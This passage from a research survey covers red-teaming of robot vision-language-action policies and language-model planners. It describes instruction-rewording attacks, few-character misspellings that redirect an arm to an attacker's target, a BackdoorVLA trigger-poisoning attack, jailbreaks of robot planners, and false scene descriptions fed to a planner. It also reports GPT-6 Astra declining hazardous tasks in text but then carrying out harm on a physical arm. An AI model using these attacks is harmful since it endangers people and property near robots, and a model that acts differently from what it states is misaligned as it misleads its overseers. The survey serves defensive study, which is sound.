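If fine-tuning had made no difference, a split as uneven as 0 and 7 would occur about three times in a thousand. The extra training paired demonstrations of the push with new sentences, which did not include the formal wording. The policy learned to connect more language to a movement people had already demonstrated.

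The nine successes with the original wording show that the ten failures were due to the rewording, not the task. A request to lift the can with two arms would also have failed ten times, because the robot has only one, and p(1 − p) is zero for both instructions. A search run only on the physical arm would therefore have given the reworded instruction the lowest possible score, even though it exposed the policy's worst weakness, which training could largely repair.

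To separate the two kinds of failure, testers need to try at least one plain request for the same outcome from the same starting states. Puthumanaillam and colleagues do this in the feasibility test they run before an attack.

### Training an attacker to write the instructions

ERT and Q-DIG use general-purpose models to write their instructions. Tong, He and colleagues (2026) instead trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the robot failed in simulation (*Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*). Attackers trained this way tend to find one kind of instruction that works and repeat it. Their method, DAERT, counters this by scoring a partly written instruction by the average value of its possible continuations, which steers the attacker toward openings that can lead to many different failures. DAERT's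 instructions reduced the average success rate of the tested policies, π0 and OpenVLA, from 93.33% to 5.85%.

Failure First's secondary account, *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, describes three filters for preserving the task. They reject malformed text, reject instructions whose similarity in meaning to the original is below 0.6, and limit length to 50 words. Failure First reports the fall to 5.85% for π0 alone and a separate fall from 76.50% to 6.25% for OpenVLA.

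The similarity filter compares two sentences without looking at the scene or running the robot. "Put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl on the stove" share nearly all their words, so a similarity model might pass one as a version of the other. In Failure First's example, a request to put milk in a basket gains demands about the carton's orientation and about leaving nearby objects alone. A robot that met these demands would still put the milk in the basket, but the task would be harder than the original. Even so, drift alone could explain π0's fall only if it affected about 94% of the instructions.

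Failure First reports that the researchers left out π0.5 because it succeeded even when told to do nothing. Its ability to succeed without a useful instruction probably depends on the scene. In Srikanth and colleagues' tests on LIBERO-Goal, where π0.5 needs the instruction to know which task to do, ERT's instructions lowered its success rate from 96.8% to 62.3%.

Ordinary speech can cause much of the same drop in success as the worst wordings that DAERT's trained adversary could find. Watts and Cui showed videos of robot tasks to acquaintances aged 11 to 85 and collected 363 different ways of asking for them. π0 succeeded with 23.0% of these requests, compared with 24.5% for deliberately convoluted ones and 36.1% for the benchmark's own wording. The benchmark figure is based on only one phrase for each of the 12 tasks.

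### Training on paraphrases

The usual fix is to train the policy on more phrasings of the same instruction. Srikanth and colleagues divided the 50 demonstrations of each LIBERO-Goal task among nine instructions, the original and eight generated ones, without recording any new demonstrations. They tested the policies on the original wording and on two held-out instructions per task from each method, with 50 rollouts per instruction.

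| Policy | Extra training | Original wording | New rephrasings | New ERT wordings | New Q-DIG wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 97.4% | 90.3% | 66.2% | 63.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Rephrasings | 62.2% | 63.4% | 53.3% | 47.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | ERT | 94.6% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 76.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Q-DIG | 93.8% | 84.7% | 66.9% | 88.9% |
| π0.5 | None | 96.8% | 90.7% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
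| π0.5 | Rephrasings | 96.8% | 96.0% | 72.7% | 71.9% |
| π0.5 | ERT | 96.4% | 95.9% | 69.6% | 74.8% |
| π0.5 | Q-DIG | 96.4% | 95.7% | 70.8% | 73.4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | None | 77.0% | 28.2% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Rephrasings | 51.6% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 42.4% |
| GR00T N1.6 | ERT | 46.6% | 30.1% | 41.9% | 33.6% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Q-DIG | 64.8% | 47.7% | 37.6% | 55.1% |

π0.5 gained on every kind of new wording and lost almost nothing on the original. GR00T usually did better on new wordings but lost between 12 and 30 points on the original. For OpenVLA-OFT, training on plain rephrasings made everything worse. Training it on Q-DIG's instructions raised success on new Q-DIG instructions by 25 points and left success on ERT's almost unchanged, so what it learned was partly specific to one style of writing.

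Srikanth and colleagues suggest that plain rephrasings harmed OpenVLA-OFT because the model that wrote them had not seen the scene. This can't fully explain the harm, since the same method helped π0.5. In SimplerEnv, it also helped OpenVLA-OFT more than any other method did, raising success on unseen wordings from 37.0% to 60.5%, compared with 52.2% for Q-DIG. The harm may also have come from leaving the original sentence with only five or six demonstrations instead of 50, but π0.5 coped with the same reduction.

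These comparisons also don't show how much of each change came from the new sentences and how much from additional training alone. Li and colleagues separated the two. In LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of episodes with its training instructions and 47.6% with a paraphrase, a loss of 38 points. After about an hour of further training on the same demonstrations with paraphrased instructions, its success rate was 2 points higher with a paraphrase than with the original. A copy that received matching extra training on the original wording still lost 32 points when given a paraphrase. The improvement from training on paraphrases carried over to phrasings that the researchers had withheld.

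A policy could also become robust to paraphrase by ignoring its instructions. Li and colleagues tested for this by giving the robot another task's instruction in the same scene. If it still completes the scene's usual task, its success didn't depend on the instruction. The retrained OpenVLA relied on its instructions as much as before. The same test explains why some policies appear robust to begin with. Paraphrases lowered the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only in LIBERO-Goal, the one suite where all of their success depended on the instruction.

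*In-Context VLA* (2026) reports a similar benefit from varied training language. When the wording changed, a policy trained on instructions from a single template fell from 95.8% to 77.2%, while one trained on diverse phrasing fell only from 97.4% to 94.6%.

### Repairs that leave the policy alone

Language models often give better answers when software asks the same question in several wordings and uses the most common answer. Li and colleagues applied this idea to OpenVLA, querying it with four wordings of the instruction at every step and executing the action closest to the other three. The success rate on LIBERO-Spatial was 68.8% when the training instruction was one of the four, lower than with that instruction alone. With three paraphrases and no training instruction, it was 53.2%.

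The reason is easiest to see for a simple average. Suppose that wording k produces the correct action plus a systematic error b_k and random noise ε_k. With K wordings, the expected squared error of the average action is

‖(1/K) Σ b_k‖² + (1/K²) Σ E‖ε_k‖².

Using more wordings reduces the second term, the noise, but it reduces the first term, the systematic error, only if the errors for different wordings point in different directions and cancel. A policy trained on one sentence per task is likely to handle most other sentences badly, and the results suggest that much of the error is the same across those sentences.

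Rewriting the instruction before the robot moves works better. Watts and Cui studied a π0 model already trained on rephrased instructions, and single changes of wording still shifted its success rate by as much as 61 percentage points. They had a language model study 5,453 scored phrases and write 10 to 20 rules, such as never changing "plate" to "dish". A second model then uses these rules to rewrite each new instruction once. On tasks that weren't used to derive the rules, this raised π0's success rate by roughly four to six percentage points from a base of about 25%, a relative gain of 16 to 27%.

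For π0.5, rewriting requests raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks in its fine-tuning data and made no difference on other tasks. Much of the gain came from a few substitutions. For example, changing "hot plate" or "burner" back to "stove" raised success by 45 percentage points on the requests that used those words.

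## Why a targeted attacker needs a task the policy can perform

A change of wording can make a robot fail at a task it does well. Making it do one particular other thing is harder. The claim that feasibility limits an attacker who wants this rests on four premises:

1. The attacker wants a particular final state, such as the bowl on the plate.
2. The attacker controls only the instruction, and sets it once before the robot moves.
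3. The scene and the policy stay as they are.
4. Whatever the instruction, the policy completes only tasks within its competence.

If all four conditions hold, the attacker must choose an outcome that the scene allows and the policy can achieve. In the LIBERO-Goal scene, putting the bowl on the plate meets both requirements, but putting the mug in the microwave does not.

### A chosen movement is not a chosen outcome

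The argument does not apply to an attacker who would be satisfied with any failure, or with one particular movement, because that attacker does not want a particular final state. According to Puthumanaillam and colleagues, Jones and colleagues (2025) added optimised text to instructions and made OpenVLA output low-level actions the researchers had chosen, over many steps and despite changing images. If the chosen action moves the gripper one centimetre to the left, 30 repetitions would move it 30 centimetres without moving the bowl.

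An attacker cannot make the robot put the bowl on the plate by forcing it to repeat a single action, because the task requires a sequence of movements. The policy already produces that sequence when somebody asks for it, so the easiest approach is to trigger it with a different text. *AttackVLA* (2025) still described targeted attacks on long action sequences as largely unexplored.

### Attackers with more control

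An attacker who can change the text while the robot moves can make the same policy do more, as Li showed by switching π0's instructions partway through a task. In principle, someone who could rewrite the text at every query and elicit any small movement could steer the arm as if by remote control, and the policy would need no skill beyond single movements.

An attacker may also be able to change the policy itself. *AttackVLA* introduces BackdoorVLA, in which the attacker adds training samples that pair a trigger (a certain word in the instruction and a certain object in view) with a long sequence of actions. The trained policy behaves normally until the trigger appears. The attacker doesn't have to find a suitable skill already in the policy, because the poisoned samples teach it one. The scene and the robot's body still limit what the robot can do. For example, one of the paper's illustrations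 shows the triggered robot picking up a bomb, which is possible only if a bomb is within reach. The argument also doesn't apply, for other reasons, to attackers who alter the images or the scene, which a later section covers.

### What counts as competence

The premise about competence is either trivial or doubtful, depending on which wordings count. The earlier definition took the best success rate over a stated set of wordings W. If W contains every possible string, it also contains the attacker's string τ_a, and

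P(s, R, Π, τ_a) ≤ max P(s, R, Π, τ), taken over all τ in W,

is true by definition. But nobody can test every string, so this version does not tell a defender which outcomes are out of reach. If W contains only plain requests, a defender can test them all, but the inequality may be false.

Much of the evidence supports the version with plain requests. In tests by Chen and colleagues, altered instructions for the LIBERO-Goal table mostly led to one of the ten demonstrated tasks. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* reports that two GR00T models completed one of those ten tasks in 61% to 73% of episodes even when told to do impossible things with objects on that table.

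However, a policy that fails when asked plainly may still be able to perform the task. A defender who asked π0.5 to "switch on the hot plate" would probably have concluded that it couldn't operate the stove. Li found that π0 rarely completed his recombined tasks when asked plainly but usually did when he blended its internal vectors for two trained instructions. It is an open question whether any fixed string could have the same effect.

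Some final states also require no skill, such as a wine bottle lying on its side, which an attacker may want. No demonstration shows this, and π0.5 might fail if asked to do it, but an arm that reaches for the wrong place could easily knock the bottle over. Spills and breakages often require no skill either. The need for a task the policy can perform therefore restricts an attacker who wants an orderly result, such as a bowl on a plate, much more than one who wants a particular thing broken.

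### Testing the target before the attack

Puthumanaillam and colleagues built the feasibility condition into their attack. In their main example, the user wants the bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on the plate. The attacker's text has to meet four conditions:

- It differs from the user's instruction by at most 12 single-character edits.
- It is readable as an instruction.
- It does not name or paraphrase the attacker's goal, and does not correct or override the user's command.
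- It still expresses the user's command.

The last condition requires a rule-based parser, a comparison with a list of known commands and a language model to agree. No person judged the texts during the search, but the researchers checked the language model's judgments against human labels.

Two predicates then test the final state of the same rollout ξ. B(ξ) is 1 if the user's task is complete, and T(ξ) is 1 if the attacker's is. The attack succeeds only if the text meets the four conditions and

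T(ξ) = 1 and B(ξ) = 0.

A bowl on the floor makes B zero but does not make T one, so it counts as a failed attack.

Before any search, the researchers run the feasibility test described earlier, in which they openly ask the policy to carry out the attacker's goal. They also run the user's own instruction from the same starting state, and they attack only if both runs succeed. They call such a combination of episode and target "attackable". If the open request fails, the combination lowers the target-feasible rate.

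The experiments therefore can't show that feasibility is necessary. Testing that would require running the same search on targets that failed the check and counting how many it still reached. Given the "hot plate" example, the policy could probably perform some of those targets.

### When similar actions lead to the same outcome

The study also gives a theorem about when an altered instruction must lead the robot to the attacker's goal. The theorem compares the attacked robot with a reference controller that reaches the goal from the same starting state. In the experiments, the reference is the same policy given the open request.

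Let s_k be the attacked robot's state at cycle k and s*_k the reference's state at the same cycle. The gap between them is δ_k = ‖s_k − s*_k‖. The mismatch ε_k is the distance between the attacked robot's action at s_k and the action the reference would take there. The reference's action must be computed at s_k, the state the altered instruction produced, because a recording of another rollout would contain the wrong states.

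The theorem assumes that small differences have proportionately small effects. For the physics F, this means

‖F(s, a) − F(s′, a′)‖ ≤ L_s‖s − s′‖ + L_u‖a − a′‖

for some constants L_s and L_u. The reference controller must likewise respond to similar states with similar actions, with constant L_*.

The gap after one cycle then has three sources. The physics carries forward the existing gap, the reference reacts differently in the two states, and the attacked robot's action differs from the reference's. Together they give

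δ_{k+1} ≤ αδ_k + L_u ε_k, where α = L_s + L_u L_*.

Both rollouts start from the same state, so δ₀ = 0. Applying the inequality K times gives the tracking bound:

δ_K ≤ L_u Σ α^{K−1−k} ε_k, summed over k from 0 to K − 1.

If α is greater than 1, early mismatches matter most. With α = 1.1 and 50 cycles, a mismatch in the first cycle counts about 107 times as much as one in the last.

To get from the final state to the outcome, the theorem needs a function h that extracts what the predicates test, such as the distance between the bowl and the plate. This function must also be stable, with constant L_h. The reference must finish inside the attacker's goal region with some margin γ_T and outside the user's with some margin γ_B. If

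L_h L_u Σ α^{K−1−k} ε_k ≤ min(γ_T, γ_B),

the attacked robot achieves the attacker's goal and fails the user's.

The assumptions are least realistic when the robot touches something, because a tiny difference in action can then have a large effect. A gripper that closes a few millimetres too far to one side, for example, may miss the rim of the bowl. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail at such moments, and also where a policy with discrete outputs switches from one action token to another. They judge every attack by running the robot, so their success rates don't depend on the theorem.

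The theorem shows that an attacker can succeed by closely imitating a controller that already achieves the goal. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so there may be other ways to succeed. A competent policy is so useful to an attacker because it supplies the controller to imitate.

The search applies the same idea by comparing the policy's actions under a candidate text with its actions under the user's instruction and under the open request. It favours texts that bring the actions closer to those under the open request, then runs the robot with promising texts and adds the resulting states to later comparisons. For π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal, this found a working text for 95.1% of attackable combinations, compared with 54.8% for a version that scored texts only on stored images and 11.7% for random small edits. The difference supports the claim that one stored image gives little information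 about where a rollout will end.

### Results for nine policies

The table lists the policies in order of target-feasible rate. The first three rate columns are averages over the four LIBERO suites, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Policy | User's instruction succeeds | Open request for the target succeeds | Attack succeeds, attackable combinations only | Attack succeeds, all episodes (calculated) |
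|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 86–89% |
| GR00T N1 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% | 84–90% |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 72–76% |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 84–89% |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 70–81% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% | 65–79% |
| MolmoAct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% | 64–77% |
| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 41–63% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 42–64% |

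An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed needs no search at all, since simply asking for the target works 69% to 95% of the time. The search makes the request look like the user's own. The successful texts differed from the user's instruction by 2.4 to 5.4 characters on average, depending on the policy. (The paper calls these figures medians, but the median of whole numbers can't be 2.4.)

When the user's task failed, the attacker's task nearly always succeeded. Under attack, OpenVLA failed the user's task in 94.6% of attackable combinations, and the attack met all the conditions for success in 91.8%. Ordinary rewording usually produces a more mixed set of failures.

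These success rates measure how often the search finds a text that works, not how reliably any one text works. In simulation, the researchers check each text with a single run, using fixed random numbers and the same starting state in which they found the text. For π0.5, the search found a text that passed this check 97.5% of the time. The same text might fail if the bowl started two centimetres away, and an attacker who cannot control the starting position needs a text that works despite such differences.

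### From attackable combinations to all episodes

The attack rates leave out episodes in which the policy would have failed without an attack. For OpenVLA, the user's instruction succeeds in 76.5% of episodes and the open request in 69.4%. Both succeed in at least 45.9% of episodes (76.5 + 69.4 − 100, if they never fail together) and at most 69.4%. An attack rate of 91.8% within this group therefore corresponds to between 42% and 64% of all episodes.

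For π0.5, the same calculation puts the group at 85.9% to 91.7% of episodes, so its attack rate of 97.5% within that group corresponds to 84% to 89% of all episodes. The two policies' attack rates differ by less than six percentage points within their groups but by at least 20 points across all episodes.

The ranges are approximate because they combine averages over four suites and treat each episode as having one target, while the study allows several. Repeating the calculation suite by suite and then averaging gives 43% to 64% for OpenVLA, almost the same as before. The range is much wider for LIBERO-Long alone. OpenVLA completes 53.7% of the users' tasks there and 48.1% of the open targets, so its attack rate of 86.0% could mean anything from under 2% to 41% of episodes. A starting state that makes one task hard probably makes the other hard too, so the true figures probably lie towards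 the upper ends of the ranges.

The conditional rate measures how well the disguise works when the policy has the skill, and the overall rate is closer to the risk the robot's owner faces.

### How a few characters redirect the arm

To trace the effect inside π0.5, Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave the policy one fixed image and an altered instruction. They replaced the internal vectors for one piece of the text at one layer with those from the original instruction, then measured how the first movements changed. Replacing the vectors for the misspelled destination word removed the shift towards the attacker's target, but doing the same for "put" or "bowl" had little effect.

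A misspelling matters because a language model breaks an unfamiliar word into several pieces, so the misspelled "stove" reaches the network as fragments. The rest of the instruction is still a command to put the bowl somewhere. If the policy retrieves the movement paired with the nearest training instruction, as the evidence for π0.5 in LIBERO-Goal suggests, a small change to the instruction can be enough to make "on the plate" nearer than "on the stove". This account goes beyond what the trace shows, but it would explain why the attack depends on the policy's competence, because a corrupted instruction could retrieve only a movement that the policy has stored.

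The trace covers the first movements from one image. To see what happens later, the researchers ran an attack, saved the resulting images, and queried the policy on each one with the original, altered and target instructions. For most of the rollout, the actions from the altered instruction were closer to those from the target instruction than to those from the original, especially where the two tasks required different movements.

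The hardware trials tested π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T N1 on an SO-100, a small tabletop arm with five joints and a gripper. The researchers fine-tuned each policy on 20 tasks with 50 demonstrations per task and searched for the altered instructions on the physical robot. Each condition had 15 trials, in which the objects' positions varied by about three centimetres and their angles by about 15 degrees. An annotator judged the final state without seeing the search history. The policies reliably carried out the user's task with the original instruction, but their success rate collapsed with the altered one.

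The same text had to work from varied positions in these trials, which partly addresses the objection about fixed starting states. But with 15 trials, a rate near 80% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The researchers also fine-tuned the policies on one fixed sentence per task. Training on paraphrases might have made these attacks harder, because it makes some policies much less sensitive to wording.

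### Why the target-feasible rates look too high

Other studies found that policies often ignore a changed instruction when the scene looks familiar. Fang and colleagues also gave policies feasible alternative tasks in LIBERO's scenes, and the policies succeeded far less often.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, open target | OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-CF | π0.5, open target | π0.5, LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
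| Goal | 95.1% | No such suite | 92.5% | No such suite |
| Spatial | 95.9% | 1.1% | 94.2% | 24.4% |
| Object | 97.2% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 5.8% |
| Long | 91.0% | 0.2% | 83.3% | 15.8% |

The high rates for LIBERO-Goal are credible because all ten tasks share a layout, so the attacker can choose a target task that the policy was trained on in the same scene. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* cites an independent result by Xie and Alanwar, who gave OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for another task in the same scene and found that it completed that task in 97% of episodes.

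The two studies are hard to reconcile in the other suites. The choice of targets could explain the difference if one study picked much easier ones. Puthumanaillam and colleagues accept a target if its objects are in the scene, the simulator can check the result, and the scene needs no changes. They chose targets before the search, without looking at attack results. These rules do not require a target that the policy has practised, and they would admit many of LIBERO-CF's tasks too. The hardware protocol requires the target to be false at the start, but the rules for simulated targets don't state this requirement. If some simulated targets were already true, an open request would pass too easily.

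Studies by other groups mostly agree with the low figures. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* cites tests by Jiang and colleagues in which four policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, received LIBERO-Object instructions naming a different object and still went for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports a less extreme result of 50.0% for a VLA policy on LIBERO-PRO. According to *Harness VLA* (2026), half of those tests redirect the instruction to another valid object or goal, and the other half swap the positions of objects. The 50.0% is an average over both kinds of test, so it is weak evidence about redirected instructions alone.

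OpenVLA-OFT's results on LIBERO-Object are the hardest to explain. Fang and colleagues found that this policy hardly needs an instruction to pick up the usual object there. Yet Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that it obeys an open request for a different outcome 97.2% of the time, and that a few altered characters redirect it in 95.0% of attackable combinations. Both sets of results could hold for different targets, but probably not for ordinary requests to pick up another object.

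Some of the study's figures also raise questions of their own:

- The success rates it lists for π0.5 with the user's instruction match those that Fang and colleagues list for π0, to a tenth of a percentage point in all four suites. Separate tests of two different models are very unlikely to agree so exactly, so these rates may come from published results for the older model.
- It gives π0.5's attack rate on LIBERO-Goal as 97.9% in one place and 95.1% in two others.
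- It reports 41.6 policy queries per successful attack and says that this includes the preliminary rollouts and the labelling of their images. By its own accounting rules, those two items alone would leave fewer than three control cycles for each rollout, which is too few to move a bowl. The figure probably counts something else.

None of this refutes the attack, and the researchers say their code, data and models are available. But the LIBERO-Goal results have much better outside support than those for the other suites, where a replication with a published list of targets would settle most of the doubt.

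### Whether more competent policies are more exposed

If the attacker's outcome has to be something the policy can do, each new skill gives the attacker another outcome to choose from. In the cube-and-plate experiments by Yang and colleagues, policies given standard fine-tuning could reliably perform four combinations. If a user asked for one of these, an attacker could realistically aim for the other three. With the researchers' improved training, the policies could also perform the other 12 combinations most of the time, which would give the attacker 15 alternatives. Nobody attacked these policies, so the experiments show only which outcomes an attacker could ask for.

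The nine-policy table measures how often policies can reach the chosen targets, not how many targets exist. The two policies with the lowest target-feasible rates also have the lowest overall attack rates, largely because targets a policy cannot reach cannot count as successes in the overall rate.

The conditional rate does not rise steadily with competence. OpenVLA-OFT has the highest target-feasible rate but the fifth-highest attack rate. VLA-0 and π0.5 reach their open targets about equally often, yet the attack succeeds against VLA-0 in 82.8% of attackable combinations and against π0.5 in 97.5%. Across all nine policies, the correlation between the target-feasible rate and the conditional rate is about 0.2. Without VLA-0 it is about 0.8, but nine policies are too few to tell whether VLA-0 is an exception.

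VLA-0 writes its movements as numbers in ordinary text and combines eight predictions for each one. Either feature might make it steadier, but the study does not separate their effects. In any case, a policy could learn more tasks while becoming less sensitive to spelling. An attacker would then have more outcomes to aim for but fewer effective ways to disguise an instruction.

### Defences that clean up the instruction

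Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five defences that process the text before it reaches the policy, but only on π0.5 in LIBERO-Goal. The attacker knew about each defence and searched for texts that worked despite it, a much more demanding test than reusing old attacks.

| Processing | Normal success retained | Attack success rate | Attack texts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
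| Standardise Unicode characters | 99.7% | 92.4% | 18.9% |
| Standardise spaces | 99.4% | 83.7% | 41.8% |
| Remove punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% | 73.6% |
| Correct spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% | 82.7% |
| Replace with the nearest validated task | 94.2% | 7.4% | 100.0% |

Tidying the characters does little because it leaves most misspellings alone. Spell correction repairs many of them, but 31.8% of the attacks still succeed. The corrector changed 82.7% of the attack texts, so at least 14.5% of the attacks succeeded even after it changed their text.

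The strongest defence replaces the submitted text with the closest command on a short list approved by the operator. It finds the closest command using shared words and edit distance. Normal performance falls to 94.2% of its former level, which would be a success rate of about 90% for π0.5 in this suite.

The remaining 7.4% is surprising. A text only counts as an attack if nearly the same comparison already finds it closest to the user's command, so the defence should almost always send that command. One difference is that the attack's filter corrects spelling before comparing and the defence does not, so a corrupted word could match the wrong task. The figures for character processing are also odd. As the paper defines it, standardising Unicode characters also standardises spaces, so it should block at least as much as standardising spaces alone, but in the table it blocks less. The order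 of the two strongest defences is clear enough, but the smaller differences may not be reliable.

Replacing an instruction with the nearest validated task removes the disguise but doesn't check who sent the instruction or whether the user wants the result. Suppose the user asks the robot to put the bowl on the stove, and somebody with access to the system changes the request to "put the bowl on the plate". The new request is on the list of validated tasks, so the defence passes it on unchanged, and π0.5 carries out openly worded requests in 92.5% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. The study excludes this attack because it forbids the attacker to name the target. A real attacker may have no such restriction, particularly if nobody reads the instructions. To stop the attack, the system would have to authenticate the sender, ask the user to confirm, or apply rules about which tasks the robot may do at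 that moment.

The operator can also shorten the list of commands. If the list omits switching on the stove, no text, disguised or open, can select that task. Users also lose the task, and the system may replace a request that is not on the list with a different command. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the robot to move a mug next to a plate, and the nearest command on the list is to put the mug on the plate.

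## Robots that plan in language and whether a harmful plan can be executed

An attacker who gets a robot's planner to write a harmful plan still needs the rest of the robot to carry it out.

### From a request to a physical result

Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, describe four parts of such a robot:

- The planner breaks the request into steps.
- A translation module converts each step into function calls or motor commands. If a VLA policy does the moving, the step reaches it as a sub-instruction, such as "pick up the bowl".
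- The motors and gripper carry out the commands.
- Sensors report the result to the planner, which can then correct the plan.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *POEX*, give the harmless example of putting a cup on a plate. With the bowl from the LIBERO-Goal table, the plan would be:

1. Grasp the bowl.
2. Move to 5 centimetres above the plate.
3. Open the gripper.

The system's checker discards any plan that is not in the required format, and an action generator turns the rest into changes in the gripper's position and angle. Even this short plan can fail in several ways.

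| Fault | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Function that does not exist | The planner calls a "place on" function that the robot's software lacks | The program stops with an error |
| Steps in the wrong order | The gripper opens before the arm moves to the plate | Every command runs, but the bowl stays where it was |
| Absent object | Somebody has removed the plate | The software finds no position to move to |
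| Unreachable pose | The plate is beyond the arm's reach | The software finds no path for the arm |
| Sub-instruction the policy never learned | The planner asks a VLA policy to turn the bowl upside down over the plate | The policy moves anyway, perhaps to do a familiar task |

Steps in the wrong order and unfamiliar sub-instructions are the hardest faults to detect because neither causes an error message. A VLA policy outputs motion for any text, so the planner has to use the camera images to check whether the step worked.

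### Executability

A plan is executable if it consists of commands that the robot can run and that have the intended effect. For a plan with commands c₁ to c_n, let s₀ be the starting state and s_i the state after command i. The plan is executable if

c_i ∈ A and Pre(c_i, s_{i−1}) = 1 for every i, and g(s_n) = 1.

A is the robot's set of commands, Pre tests whether a command's preconditions hold, and g is the success predicate for the intended result. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) use such preconditions in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, where a simulated robot can grab an object only if its hands are empty, it is near the object, and the object is one it can pick up.

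The test on the final state is necessary because a plan can run without doing what the user asked. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots controlled by model-written programs, cites an example from a benchmark called Planetarium. GPT-4o translated task descriptions from ordinary language into a formal planning language. Planning software could solve 94.4% of the resulting problems, but only 24.8% matched the original descriptions.

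Executability depends on the four levels of feasibility, since no plan can put the bowl on a missing plate. But an instruction can be feasible even when a particular plan for carrying it out is not executable. For example, a plan fails if it calls a function that does not exist, but a corrected plan may work.

A planner can also make more tasks feasible by dividing them into steps that the policy can already perform. π0, for example, nearly always failed the recombined LIBERO-Goal tasks with one fixed instruction but usually succeeded when the instruction switched partway through. Planners routinely switch instructions, so an attacker who controls the plan may be able to combine skills in ways that a single instruction can't trigger.

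### Four criteria for a successful attack

Suppose a packet of cream cheese is on the stove and an attacker wants the robot to switch the stove on. Researchers could count the attack as successful at any of four points.

| Criterion | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Not refusing | The planner has not declined the request |
| Producing a valid plan | The planner has written commands that the robot's software accepts |
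| Running the plan | The arm has completed the commands without an error |
| Reaching the final state | The stove is on and the packet is on it |

*BadRobot* (2024), an early study of attacks on robots with language-model planners, includes an automated evaluation in which GPT-4 scores how harmful the model's response is, with the lowest score for a refusal. The score does not depend on whether a robot could act on the response. According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026), a successful attack must also produce a plan that fits the robot's commands and physical limits. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) has the strictest criterion of the three, because executing the plan must achieve the attacker's goal.

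An attack's measured success rate can depend entirely on what counts as success. Li and colleagues report a test by Grover (2026) in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a small physical arm by setting its joint positions. The model refused none of 15 hazardous trials and completed the harm in four. It had declined all 15 when asked beforehand, with the same starting images, whether it would carry out the instructions. The attack success rate is therefore 0% if researchers ask the model what it would do, 100% if they count every trial without a refusal, and 27% if they check the final state for harm.

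Harmful text is weaker evidence of danger than a harmful act, and a model's refusal in text is also weak evidence that it is safe. Li and colleagues cite simulated tests in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful robot instructions phrased as text requests, 25% when they had to write a program for the robot, and 18% to 19% when they commanded the arm directly.

The text also leaves out the robot's surroundings. Huang and colleagues point out that "move forward" may be safe in an open space but catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

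Even checks on the final state can be wrong. An audit described by Li and colleagues found 22 bugs in seven simulated benchmarks, including a predicate that counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. Language models that judge from images tend to mark failures as successes. One did so for 61 of 101 failed runs. In a security test, the same error would inflate the attack success rate.

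### How often harmful plans lead to harmful acts

According to Li and colleagues, Lu and colleagues showed in 2024 that many attacks produce plans that look harmful but do not lead to harmful actions. The plans call functions that do not exist, contain logical errors or require movements the robot cannot make. Li and colleagues call the work POEF, but Lu and colleagues named it POEX, short for "policy executable", and kept that name in their August 2025 revision.

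Lu and colleagues tested 20 language models and concluded that attacks designed for chatbots do not carry over to robots, partly because the resulting plans often fail to run. They then built an attack that favours executable plans and tried it on three openly available models with 150 harmful instructions. It bypassed the models' safeguards, with an average acceptance rate of 70% and an execution success rate of 60%. If both figures are shares of all the instructions, about six in seven accepted requests led to successful execution. Because the attack was designed to produce executable plans, this proportion is a poor estimate of how often other harmful plans would run.

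Without such an attack, the gap between accepting a harmful task and completing it can be larger. SafeAgentBench, another benchmark that Li and colleagues describe, gives planners hazardous household tasks in simulation. ProgPrompt, a planning system, used GPT-4 and rejected 7% of the detailed tasks and reached the hazardous final state in 51%. In the other 42%, it neither refused nor caused the specified harm.

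More capable systems may carry out more of their harmful plans. In the ArmedAgent benchmark, coding agents control a robot arm without task-specific training. With models from the GPT-6 series, human annotators judged the attack successful in 72% to 94% of cases. The testers also gave GPT-6 Astra one attempt at each of five harmful tasks on a physical arm, and it completed all five. Five trials are very few, and the tasks differed from Grover's, so the two physical tests don't establish a reliable trend. But a planner that retries after an error message could repair a harmful plan in the same way as a harmless one.

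### When the planner gets a false description of the scene

*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how often harmful plans fail to be carried out. Many planners receive a text description of the scene, which lists the objects, their positions and what the robot has done so far. The researchers put false facts into this description and left the user's instruction unchanged. The attack requires influence over some component that produces the description, and the study does not measure how likely an attacker is to have it.

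Each case had a fixed goal for the attacker, such as making the robot pick up a tomato instead of bread. Liu and colleagues kept a goal only if its objects were in the scene and the simulator could support the interactions and check the result. This filter has the same purpose as the open-target rollout check used for VLA policies, but it does not show that the robot could complete the task.

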